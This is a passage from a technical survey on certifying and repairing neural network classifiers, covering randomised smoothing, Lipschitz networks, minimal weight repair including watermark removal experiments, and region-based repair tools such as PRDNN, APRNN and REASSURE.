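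Rounding each pixel value to 0 or 1 fails on natural images. CIFAR-10 values have a mean of about 0.473 and a standard deviation of about 0.252, so the average of p(1 − p), where p is a value, is 0.186, roughly ten times the MNIST figure. This product is at most 0.16 for values outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8 and at most 0.25 for values inside it, so at least 28% of the values must lie inside. Rounding also enlarges small perturbations to values near the threshold. Changing a value from 127 to 128 out of 255 changes the rounded value from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Finally, rounding leaves only eight colours, which removes much of the shading that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

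*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result that changing the distribution of pixel values, while preserving what the images show, can drastically alter a network's robustness, even if the network is retrained on the changed images. The difference in pixel values between MNIST and CIFAR-10 may also be one reason König's comparison produced mostly proofs on MNIST and mostly counterexamples on CIFAR-10 at the same ε.

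A high certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 proves that a classifier is robust on most of the test digits, but it is little evidence of how large an ε a photograph classifier could withstand. Even on MNIST, no classifier can label every image correctly at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can turn them all into the same uniform grey.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing reaches full-size ImageNet because it doesn't bound the network's layers at all. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

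g(x) = the most likely label of f(x + η), where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every input value.

Suppose that label A has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives label A for every input within a distance of

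R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p_A of 0.99 gives 1.16.

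The proof uses the worst network that fits the probability p_A, one that gives label A on one side of a flat boundary and another label on the other side. For label A to have probability p_A, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the input straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of A, which reaches one half when the input gets there. For any other network with the same p_A, the probability of A cannot fall to one half after a smaller move.

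Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method uses samples to compute a lower confidence limit for it. With 100,000 samples and an allowed error probability of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same label. The largest possible radius is then 3.81σ. Doubling that radius would take several hundred trillion samples.

Cohen and co-authors certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before a large classifier labelled the image, without retraining either network. Both figures are far above the 14% for downscaled ImageNet, but they are for a different guarantee.

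The 0.5 is an ℓ2 distance, so it allows an attacker to change a single input value by 127 brightness levels, or all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image by a third of a level each. The certificate therefore doesn't cover local robustness at ε = 1/255, where every value may change by a full level. That would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.5. De Palma notes that smoothing works best for ℓ2 perturbations.

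Smoothing also gives up several things that a deterministic proof provides:

- Each certificate can be wrong with a small probability. At 0.1% per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.
- The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its label under a tiny perturbation.
- Every certified answer needs thousands of runs of the network, and the method may decline to answer if no label has a clear majority.
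- More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

Mao and colleagues found that comparisons in certified training were unreliable. They warn that comparisons between studies of smoothing may be as unreliable, because these studies also differ in their networks, training and noise.

### Networks with bounded Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a margin has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at the original input, it stays positive for every input change smaller than m/L. The proof takes one run of the network and uses no randomness.

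Multiplying the constants of the layers is a simple way to bound L, but the result is often loose. In the two-input example, the first layer can multiply the largest input change by up to 3, since |1| + |−2| = 3. The margin 2(h₂ − h₁) multiplies it by up to 4 more, so L is at most 12. The margin at ⟨3, 4⟩ is 4, so this bound proves the label for ε below 4/12 = 1/3, while intervals proved it up to 2/3. The Lipschitz radius is smaller because the bound doesn't account for the first neuron being inactive near this input.

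Lipschitz networks avoid much of this loss because their design limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. In SortNet, for example, no output can change by more than the largest change in any input value. If each input value can change by at most ε = 8/255, the correct output can fall by at most 8/255 and any other output can rise by at most 8/255. A margin above 16/255 between the correct output and the next highest therefore proves that the prediction will not change.

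Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to ImageNet in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, using a redesigned residual network. They certified about 35% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. That is half the share that smoothing certified at a radius more than three times as large, but the proofs are deterministic. If all values of a 224×224 image change equally, this radius allows each to change by less than a tenth of a brightness level, so the result doesn't close the gap for local robustness either.

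### Findings compared

| Finding on small datasets | On larger data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the loss make networks easier to verify but cost clean accuracy | Confirmed | Holds on TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet |
| Looser bounds train better certified networks | Weakened | CROWN-IBP beats IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the two are close on TinyImageNet |
| All certified training methods perform about equally | Weakened | True on MNIST at 0.3, but MTL-IBP leads IBP by nine points on TinyImageNet |
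| An attack-trained teacher improves certified networks | Confirmed | Small gains on 64×64 ImageNet |
| Certified networks resist attacks as well as attack-trained ones | Weakened | They fall behind on TinyImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet |
| Networks can be certified at ε = 0.3 | Weakened | Depends on nearly black and white pixels |
| Certified training helps with some image corruptions | Untested | Mao and colleagues report only MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

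## Minimal repair: the smallest weight change that corrects an error

Minimal repair makes the smallest change to a trained network's weights that corrects a list of known errors, whereas certified training chooses all the weights anew. Goldberger and colleagues showed in 2020 that an ordinary verifier can find the smallest change if only one layer is modified.

### The problem

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network N, δ for the changes to them, and S for a finite set of inputs. The minimal repair problem is then:

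minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: with weights θ + δ, N gives an acceptable output for every x in S.

*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) defines acceptable outputs by a list of linear inequalities, which can differ between inputs. For an MNIST digit, nine inequalities require the correct label's output to be larger than each of the others. The repair doesn't change the number of layers or neurons.

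The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the weight change δ, and which change counts as smallest depends on the norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single weight, ignoring sign. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights. Moving 100 weights by 0.01 each gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L1 norm of 1. Moving one weight by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so the first change is smaller under L∞ and the second is smaller under L1.

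Nothing in the problem refers to inputs outside S, so a minimal repair can still change their labels.

### From repair to verification

A verifier normally holds the weights fixed and lets the input vary. The reduction of Goldberger and colleagues instead fixes the input x and lets the weights of the layer under repair vary. With x fixed, the values entering that layer are known, so each neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the weight changes. One can therefore build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes. Its first layer uses the known values as weights and the original sums as biases, and its later layers are copied from the original network.

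The verifier then checks local robustness on this new network, that is, whether the old, wrong label keeps the highest output as long as no weight changes by more than d. If the verifier proves this, changing each weight in that layer by at most d cannot correct the error. If it finds a counterexample, that counterexample is a list of weight changes that corrects the error.

A binary search finds the smallest weight change, d, that corrects the error. Each answer from the verifier halves the range that can contain the smallest d, so ten queries narrow a range of width 1 to a width of less than 0.001. With a sound and complete verifier, the result is the true minimum for that layer, to within this tolerance. If the verifier times out, the search still gives a range that contains the minimum, but that range may be wide.

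### A worked example

The two-input network from earlier gives ⟨3, 4⟩ label 2. Suppose that the correct label is 1 and that only the first layer may change. If w₁ to w₄ are the changes to its four weights, the values entering the ReLUs are

z₁ = (1 + w₁)x₁ + (−2 + w₃)x₂ and z₂ = (2 + w₂)x₁ + (−1 + w₄)x₂.

At ⟨3, 4⟩ they become

z₁ = 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 and z₂ = 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2.

The network outputs label 1 if ReLU(z₁) is larger than ReLU(z₂). If no weight changes by more than d, the largest possible z₁ is 7d − 5 and the smallest possible z₂ is 2 − 7d.

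At d = 2/7, or about 0.29, z₂ can reach zero. Since z₁ is still negative, both ReLUs give zero and the outputs tie. Goldberger and colleagues only require the first output to be at least as large as the second in this example, so they would accept this repair. Label 1 wins outright only if z₁ is positive, which requires d to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. Accepting ties therefore reduces the required d by a factor of 2.5. Refaeli and Katz avoid the ambiguity by requiring a small gap between the outputs, such as 0.1.

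A binary search for the outright win would start with the range from 0 to 1. The verifier would find that 0.5 is too small, 0.75 is enough, 0.625 and 0.6875 are too small, and 0.71875 is enough.

Correcting the error in the output layer takes a larger change. The hidden values at ⟨3, 4⟩ are 0 and 2, so only the two output weights from the second hidden neuron matter. They are −1 and 1, and both must move by 1 to produce a tie, or by slightly more for the network to output label 1.

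### Small weight changes and large changes in behaviour

The table gives four first-layer repairs that all move ⟨3, 4⟩ to label 1. The last column shows what happens to ⟨4, 3⟩, which had label 2 before the repair.

| Repair | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | Largest change | Total change | Label of ⟨4, 3⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights by the same amount | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1 |
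| Uneven | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.65 | 0.72 | 2.29 | 2 |
| Smallest Euclidean change | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.81 | −0.32 | 0.81 | 1.97 | 2 |
| One weight only | 0 | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 2 |

The first two repairs have the same largest change, so they are equal under the largest-change norm, but they behave very differently. Among inputs with two positive values, the original network gives label 2 whenever x₂ is less than 2x₁, and a tie otherwise. After the equal repair, the network never gives label 2 for these inputs, and it gives label 1 whenever x₂ is less than about 1.34x₁. After the uneven repair, it still gives label 2 when x₂ is less than about 1.30x₁, and it gives label 1 only when x₂ is between about 1.30x₁ and 1.34x₁.

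Any change to the output weights that moves either ⟨3, 4⟩ or ⟨4, 3⟩ to label 1 also moves the other, because their hidden values are ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨0, 5⟩ and the network has no biases.

The Euclidean row comes from a formula in Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*. If z is the list of values entering a layer and u is the change needed in the sums that the layer computes, the smallest change to the weight matrix is

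u zᵀ / ‖z‖², with size ‖u‖ / ‖z‖.

Here the size is the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm. For the table, z is ⟨3, 4⟩ and u is ⟨5.04, −2⟩, which moves the sums from ⟨−5, 2⟩ to ⟨0.04, 0⟩. The formula is exact if the later layers can be inverted, so that the desired output determines u. ReLU layers can't be inverted, because many sums lead to the same output. One then has to choose a target for the sums, and the formula gives an upper bound on the smallest change.

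Other researchers have raised the same objection to using the size of a weight change as a stand-in for the change in behaviour. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the output for one point but makes the output for another, ⟨100, 20⟩, wrong. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) argues that limiting a repair to a few weights or one layer doesn't limit how much the network's outputs can change, because even a single weight can affect the output for every input.

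*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* minimises the original training loss instead of the size of the weight change, while requiring correct outputs on the specified points. The loss measures the network's behaviour directly, but computing it needs data from the original task, as retraining does.

S can also include correctly classified inputs, which must keep their labels. If ⟨4, 3⟩ must keep label 2, the equal repair is no longer allowed, but the uneven one is. The minimum possible value of the largest weight change therefore stays just over 5/7, but the added input gives the verifier more to check.

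### More points and more layers

Every point in S needs its own copy of the layers after the change. For ⟨4, 3⟩, the sums in the example are

z₁ = 4w₁ + 3w₃ − 2 and z₂ = 4w₂ + 3w₄ + 5.

These use the same four weight changes as before, but z₁, which was negative for ⟨3, 4⟩, might now be positive. The verifier has to track both sets of ReLUs at once. Repairing the first layer of a network with 150 hidden neurons at 100 points would involve 15,000 ReLUs.

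The output layer is much easier to repair because no ReLUs follow it. The hidden values stay fixed, so the outputs are linear in the weight changes. To minimise the largest change, a linear program can find the smallest M such that every change lies between −M and M and every listed point gets an acceptable output, so the binary search is unnecessary.

A linear program can minimise the total change, although Goldberger and colleagues say that the absolute values in the norm prevent this. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* points out that this can be done by adding a variable tᵢ for each weight change wᵢ, requiring tᵢ to be at least wᵢ and at least −wᵢ, and minimising the sum of the tᵢ. The paper also repairs earlier layers by linear programming. It uses a fixed copy of the weights to decide which neurons are active and an editable copy to calculate their values, so the result is no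 longer an ordinary network.

Changing several layers at once adds a different difficulty. If the output weights can change too, the first output in the example contains the term

(1 + w₅) · ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5),

which multiplies unknowns by each other. The problem is then non-convex in a way that a verifier can't resolve by splitting cases, as with the products in attention. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is also a solution. Suppose a network without ReLUs multiplies its input first by a and then by b, and its output for the input 1 must be at least 1. Setting both weights to 1 works, and so does setting both to −1, but their average sets both to 0 and gives the output 0.

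*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers whether some choice of weights within given ranges can make a network's outputs meet given linear conditions. It proves that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, the problem that defines the class ∃ℝ. This holds even if the ranges are very narrow, and even for networks with no ReLUs, which ordinary verification handles quickly. So the problem has no mixed-integer encoding of manageable size unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

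Wurm's proof uses a single fixed input, so it applies to repair at one point if the outputs must satisfy exact equations. The proof also requires some weights to appear in two places in the network, as convolutional weights do. Whether the problem is equally hard when each weight appears only once is an open question.

### Removing watermarks from an MNIST classifier

Goldberger and colleagues first tested their method on watermarks. A watermark is a secret input that the owner trains the network to label in an unexpected way, so that the owner can later recognise a copy of the network. Removing a watermark is the same mathematical problem as repair, because both require finding the smallest weight change that makes the network label a given input differently.

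Researchers trained an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 150 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and gave it 100 watermarks. To remove watermarks, they changed only the 1,500 weights of the output layer. Before any change, the network classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly. The table shows its accuracy after they removed one or more watermarks.

| Watermarks removed | Norm | Average size of change | Average accuracy | Range |
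|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest change | 0.34 | 87% | 86–88% |
| 1 | Total change | 27.95 | 94% | 56–97% |
| 5 | Largest change | 0.79 | 59% | 47–80% |
| 5 | Total change | 118.09 | 86% | 51–97% |
| 25 | Largest change | 1.86 | 9% | 0.3–41% |
| 100 | Largest change | 2.18 | 5% | one case |

Under the largest-change norm, changing the label of a single image lowered accuracy by ten points on average, even though no smaller change to the output layer would have worked. Removing all 100 watermarks left the network less accurate than random guessing, which would get about 10% right. Under the total-change norm, the average drop was smaller, but the worst single removal lowered accuracy to 56%.

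A short calculation explains much of the difference between the norms. Let g be the gap between the watermark's label and the label with the second-highest output, and let h₁, h₂, … be the hidden values, none of which is negative. Lowering every weight into the old label by d and raising every weight into the new one by d closes the gap by 2d(h₁ + h₂ + …). The smallest largest change is therefore

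d = g / (2(h₁ + h₂ + …)).

Under the total-change norm, the smallest repair changes only one weight, from the hidden neuron with the highest value, by g divided by that value. In the example Goldberger and colleagues plot, the total-change repair moved one weight by 35.3, while the largest-change repair moved almost all 1,500 weights by up to 0.32.

Only 300 of those weights lead to the two labels involved. The others didn't need to move, but the largest-change norm doesn't penalise moving them by up to the maximum. These changes may account for some of the lost accuracy.

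In both formulas the size of the change grows with g, so switching to the label with the second-highest output always takes the smallest change. Goldberger and colleagues observed this for every watermark. They conclude that a resilient watermark should have a large gap between its two highest outputs. The hardest watermark to remove needed about 26% more change than the easiest under the largest-change norm, and about 67% more under the total-change norm.

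These figures are only upper limits on the watermarks' resilience. The paper calls a set of watermarks δ-resilient if no weight change of size δ or less anywhere in the network alters their labels, but the experiment changed only the output layer. A smaller change to an earlier layer, or to several layers together, might remove them.

The watermarks weren't independent either. In one experiment, a repair aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100 without a significant loss of accuracy. A repair can therefore change a network's outputs on many inputs it wasn't aimed at, with little effect on its accuracy in a standard test.

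### Repairing an ACAS Xu network

In the second experiment, Goldberger and colleagues tried to make a network satisfy a property everywhere in a region instead of at a few listed points. The property was that an ACAS Xu network should advise a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions, and verification had already found a counterexample. They used the loop of repair and verification described at the start.

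The repairs altered only the last layer, and their size was measured as the total change in the weights. The first two repairs each changed one weight, and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. The program was stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the network from the third repair. At least some of the original errors were gone, but nobody had proved that the network satisfied the property.

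The counterexamples were fairly far apart, which Goldberger and colleagues take to mean that the violation wasn't minor. Correcting a handful of points takes only a linear program or a small verification query, so the loop stalled at checking the whole region. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* later repaired an ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of such a region and proved the repair correct at every point on them.

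### Changing several layers with 3M-DNN

The smallest repair that may change several layers is never larger than the smallest repair to just one of them, since the other layers can be left alone. Evans and Tanner measured how much changing more layers helps in a ten-layer network without ReLUs, trained on an artificial problem with two inputs and four classes. They changed the label of one training point and retrained the first k layers with a penalty on weight changes. The total size of the change fell as k grew. They have an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer, but not for several.

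Refaeli and Katz built a tool, 3M-DNN, that searches for such repairs without multiplying unknown weights by each other. It cuts the network at one or more separation layers and chooses new values for the neurons in these layers for each point in S. Every part of the network then has known inputs and required outputs, so the tool can repair each part with the single-layer method of Goldberger and colleagues. The size of the whole repair is the sum of the parts' change sizes under the total-change norm, or the maximum of them under the largest-change norm. The tool keeps the smallest repair it has found and tries new values until time runs out.

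One example network has one input, three hidden layers with two neurons each, and two outputs. For the input 1, the outputs are 11 and −11, and the repair must raise the second output above the first by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair changes one output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21.

Changing weights in two layers lowers the total change to 2.11. An early weight of 0.01 feeds a neuron whose value the next layer multiplies by 1,000. Setting that weight to zero changes it by only 0.01 but removes a hidden value of 10. One output weight then has to move from −1 to 1.1, a change of 2.1.

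Refaeli and Katz note that 2.11 isn't necessarily the minimum, and a smaller repair does exist. Raising the early weight from 0.01 to 0.046 increases the hidden value from 10 to 46. The output weight then only has to fall to −1.046, rather than to −1.21 as in the single-layer repair, and the total change is about 2.08. To find this repair, 3M-DNN would have to propose a higher value at the separation layer instead of zero. If the underlying verifier is sound, 3M-DNN's repairs correct the listed points, but 3M-DNN can't prove that they are the smallest.

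The tool considers only values on a grid, and it shifts a separation layer's values by the same amounts for all points in S. Refaeli and Katz compared three ways to search the grid on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons, using the largest-change norm and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Random search picks grid points without using earlier results. Greedy search starts from the original values, tries a step up and down for each neuron, and moves to the result with the smallest weight change. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go-playing programs use, also explores steps that look worse at first.

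Across 100 tasks with one point to correct, random search needed an average weight change of 0.152 and left the network with 68.7% accuracy. Greedy search needed 0.013 and tree search 0.014, both with 94.3% accuracy, so the more elaborate tree search brought no clear benefit.

The next table compares greedy search over two layers with repairing only the output layer. The one- and two-layer rows each cover 2,000 tasks, and the three-layer result comes from a single run with a one-hour limit.

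| Points corrected | Layers changed | Average largest change | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output layer only | 0.0307 | 93.9% | 58.5% |
| 1 | Two | 0.0305 | 94.0% | 58.6% |
| 2 | Output layer only | 0.0464 | 91.6% | 31.2% |
| 2 | Two | 0.0459 | 91.8% | 31.2% |
| 1 | Three | 0.2510 | 88.6% | – |

The two-layer repairs changed the weights only about 1% less on average than the single-layer repairs, and accuracy was less than 0.2 points higher, though Refaeli and Katz call these results superior. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute. Greedy search starts from the original intermediate values, where the change is the same size as in the output-layer repair, so it would be surprising if it ended with a larger one.

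Refaeli and Katz don't report the network's accuracy before repair, but the best repaired networks reached about 96%, so correcting one digit probably lowered accuracy by around two points on average. This is much less than the ten points for removing a watermark, perhaps because ordinary errors tend to have smaller gaps between the two highest outputs, whereas the owner trains the network to give each watermark its unusual label. Some repairs were much worse than average, including a repair of two digits that reduced accuracy to 31%.

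The three-layer repair used a larger change than any of the 2,000 output-layer repairs for one point, the largest of which was 0.19. Allowing changes to more layers can't increase the true minimum for a given point, so the search probably stopped far from that minimum.

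## Repair over whole regions of inputs

A repair that corrects a list of inputs can leave errors at nearby inputs. In the last section's example, the uneven repair changed the label of ⟨3, 4⟩ from 2 to 1, but ⟨3.1, 3.9⟩ still gets label 2. Getting label 1 throughout a small square around ⟨3, 4⟩ requires repairing the network over the whole square, which contains infinitely many points.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* judges repairs by four measures: efficacy, generalisation, drawdown and time. Efficacy is the share of the repair set (the inputs to be corrected) that the repaired network classifies correctly. Generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set, and drawdown is the loss of accuracy on other inputs. For example, if someone repairs a digit classifier using a few foggy images, generalisation is the gain in accuracy on other foggy images and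 drawdown is the loss on clear ones.

### Alternating repair and verification

A popular approach is the loop of repair and verification described earlier. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat this loop as a way to solve one large optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to: s(N(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

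Here θ stands for the weights of the network N, and J is the quantity the repair should keep low, such as the training loss or the size of the weight change. The function s scores an output and is negative exactly when the output is unacceptable. For a classifier, s can be the smallest margin.

X contains infinitely many inputs, so a solver can't handle all the constraints one by one. The loop starts by minimising J with no constraints. A verifier then finds the input with the lowest s, and the loop adds the constraint for that input and minimises J again. It repeats this until the lowest s is no longer negative. If every step finds the true minimum, the final network is the best possible repair, because it meets all the constraints and any network with a lower J violates at least one of those already added.

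Whether the loop always stops depends on the model and on the counterexamples.

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexamples used | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polytope | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded set | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded set | Worst | No |
| Any of these, even a linear model | Bounded set | Any | No |

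The proofs that the repair loop ends for linear models and single neurons rely on the corners of the allowed input set. Some corner is always a worst counterexample, and there are finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually returns one that is already on the list. The model already meets that constraint, so the loop ends. In a network with hidden layers, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the set and can move after each repair, so the argument fails. It is unknown whether the loop always ends for these networks, including when they are repaired for local robustness or the ACAS Xu properties.

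Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may not be the worst. Boetius and colleagues use a model with a single weight to show that repair may then never finish. The model computes θ − x for inputs from 0 to 1, and its output must not be negative, so θ has to be at least 1. Repair minimizes J = |θ|, so each correction raises θ just enough to fix the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, one correction is enough. But if it returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2, θ never reaches 1/2 and the loop runs forever.

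This problem did not show up in their experiments. They repaired a small convolutional MNIST network with about 65,000 parameters for local robustness at ε = 0.03 on 50 groups of 25 training images, one group at a time. They also repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping at the first one was usually faster overall. A projected gradient descent attack sped up the MNIST repairs further. It was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse counterexamples. They ran the verifier only when the attack found no more counterexamples.

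Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications covering 25 images have no practical relevance. The ACAS Xu networks all violated property 2, but Katz and colleagues had judged those violations acceptable, so repairing them tested the method without making the system safer.

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes each repair easier by dividing the input set. If the verifier can't prove the specification on the whole set, the program halves the set and tries each half separately. When it can't divide a part further, it takes one counterexample, finds the neuron that contributes most to the error and adjusts that neuron's output. It repeats this until the verifier proves the specification for that part or the program reaches a limit. This produces a collection of slightly different networks and a gate that selects one according to where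 the input lies.

Dong and colleagues tried this on 587 tasks. The success rate was 98% for ACAS Xu, 95% for MNIST and 97% for CIFAR-10, and the average repair took between two and seven minutes. The repaired networks agreed with the originals 97.5% of the time, but this doesn't measure accuracy, since a disagreement can be a correction or a new error.

### Repair as a linear program

Changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the values that neurons compute and moves the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. These boundaries divide the inputs into linear regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the network is a linear function.

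PRDNN, the tool from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, uses a fixed copy of the weights to set the boundaries between linear regions and an editable copy to set the values. If a neuron is active in the fixed copy, its counterpart in the editable copy passes on its value even when that value is negative. This makes the outputs linear in the changes to any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that works or prove that none does.

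In the two-input example, only the second hidden neuron is active at ⟨3, 4⟩. After the repair, its value is 2 + 3w₂ + 4w₄, and the network outputs label 1 when this is negative. Making it negative requires a maximum weight change of just over 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with 5/7 in the ordinary network.

PRDNN repairs a region by correcting its corners. This works because a linear function that satisfies linear inequalities at every corner of a polytope also satisfies them everywhere inside. The square with ε = 0.5 around ⟨3, 4⟩ lies in a single linear region, so correcting its four corners is enough. The hardest corner to correct is ⟨3.5, 3.5⟩, where the second neuron's value becomes 3.5(1 + w₂ + w₄). The largest change must therefore exceed 0.5, compared with 0.29 when repairing only the single point.

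At ε = 1, the square also contains the triangle described earlier, where the labels tie. Both hidden neurons are inactive there and the network has no biases, so no change to the editable weights can give label 1 the highest score. Solving the linear program would prove this.

The repaired network's outputs can jump suddenly at the region's boundary. If w₂ and w₄ are both −0.3, the outputs near ⟨3, 6⟩ are close to 2.7 and −2.7 just inside the boundary, but both are zero just outside it.

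The number of linear regions is a more serious limit, because the tool has to list every region that the specification touches. For a network with m neurons and a set with n dimensions, the expected number grows in proportion to mⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so mⁿ is 90,000 for two dimensions and 2.4 trillion for five. The tool therefore handles lines and two-dimensional slices, while the allowed set around an MNIST image has 784 dimensions.

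### Keeping the original architecture

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) avoid the second copy of the weights in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, APRNN, adds constraints that keep each neuron as it was at the listed point before the repair, either active or inactive. This makes the outputs of an ordinary network linear in the changes to its weights and biases. APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

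Whether a repair exists can depend on whether the later biases are allowed to change. In the example, the second hidden neuron has to stay active, so its value can't become negative, and changing the first layer alone never makes label 1 win. If the output biases can change too, changes no larger than just over 2/9 (about 0.22) are enough. But the new output biases apply to every input, so among inputs with two positive values, label 1 now also wins wherever the outputs used to tie.

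APRNN can fail to find a repair that exists, because the constraints exclude every repair that switches a neuron on or off. In return, it only has to solve a linear program, which can be done in polynomial time.

The user specifies a region by listing its corners. If the same neurons are active at every corner, the network is linear on the whole region and checking the corners is enough. This avoids listing the linear regions. The approach suits lines and other shapes with few corners, but a box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so it still can't handle ordinary local robustness. Tao and colleagues say it can repair ImageNet networks as large as ResNet152, and is more efficient, scales better and generalises better than both PRDNN and a patching tool called REASSURE.

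### Patches for single linear regions

REASSURE, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that outputs zero for most inputs. For each misclassified input, it finds the linear region around it and uses a linear program to find a linear correction that makes the outputs acceptable throughout the region. The program minimises the largest change in the outputs rather than the change in the weights.

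The patch also has to switch the correction off outside the region. Each side of the region corresponds to a condition t ≥ 0, where t is a linear function of the input. The function

ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt)

is 1 when t ≥ 0 and falls to 0 at t = −1/γ. With a large γ, the correction fades out very close to the region. The paper proves that if γ is large enough, the patch leaves regions that don't touch the repaired one unchanged and doesn't introduce errors into neighbouring regions that had none. It doesn't provide a way to calculate how large γ has to be.

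A patch applies in the same way to every input in its linear region. In the two-input example, ⟨3, 4⟩ and ⟨4, 3⟩ lie in the same region, so a patch that gives ⟨3, 4⟩ label 1 would also change the output for ⟨4, 3⟩, even if label 2 was correct there.

Image networks seem to have the opposite problem, in that their regions are too small for a repair to affect many other inputs. REASSURE corrected 100 misclassified images from the MNIST test set, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those images make up 1% of the test set, so the patches probably corrected hardly any others. The gains after 10, 20 and 50 corrections also match the number of images corrected.

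The patches keep drawdown low. On the watermarked MNIST network of Goldberger and colleagues, REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8%, while the smallest weight changes had reduced it to about 5%. On HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and five layers of 25 neurons, REASSURE repaired 87 linear regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. PRDNN took 26 seconds on the same task and reduced accuracy to 85.6%.

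However, REASSURE makes the network larger with every region it repairs. On HCAS, each region added 66 parameters on average, so 87 regions added about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000. PRDNN only doubles the size of a network, however many regions it repairs. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with about 60 million parameters, patches that started at the input would have needed about 500 million new parameters on average. REASSURE started them at a late hidden layer instead, which reduced this to 500,000. Such a patch affects all images with similar values in that layer, which may not look alike.

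### Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the inputs to be corrected, usually without the original data. It provides no proof, so whether it is worth using depends on how well it performs on the other measures.

The first comparison in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* uses a fully connected MNIST network with three layers and 88,010 parameters. The network classifies 96.5% of clear digits correctly but only about 20% of foggy ones. Each specification requires the network to give the same label to every image on the line from a clear image to its foggy version. One hundred lines cross about 8,000 linear regions. Fine-tuning used points sampled from the lines. The table gives drawdown and generalisation in percentage points.

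| Method | Drawdown, 10 lines | Generalisation, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Generalisation, 100 lines | Time, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, last layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

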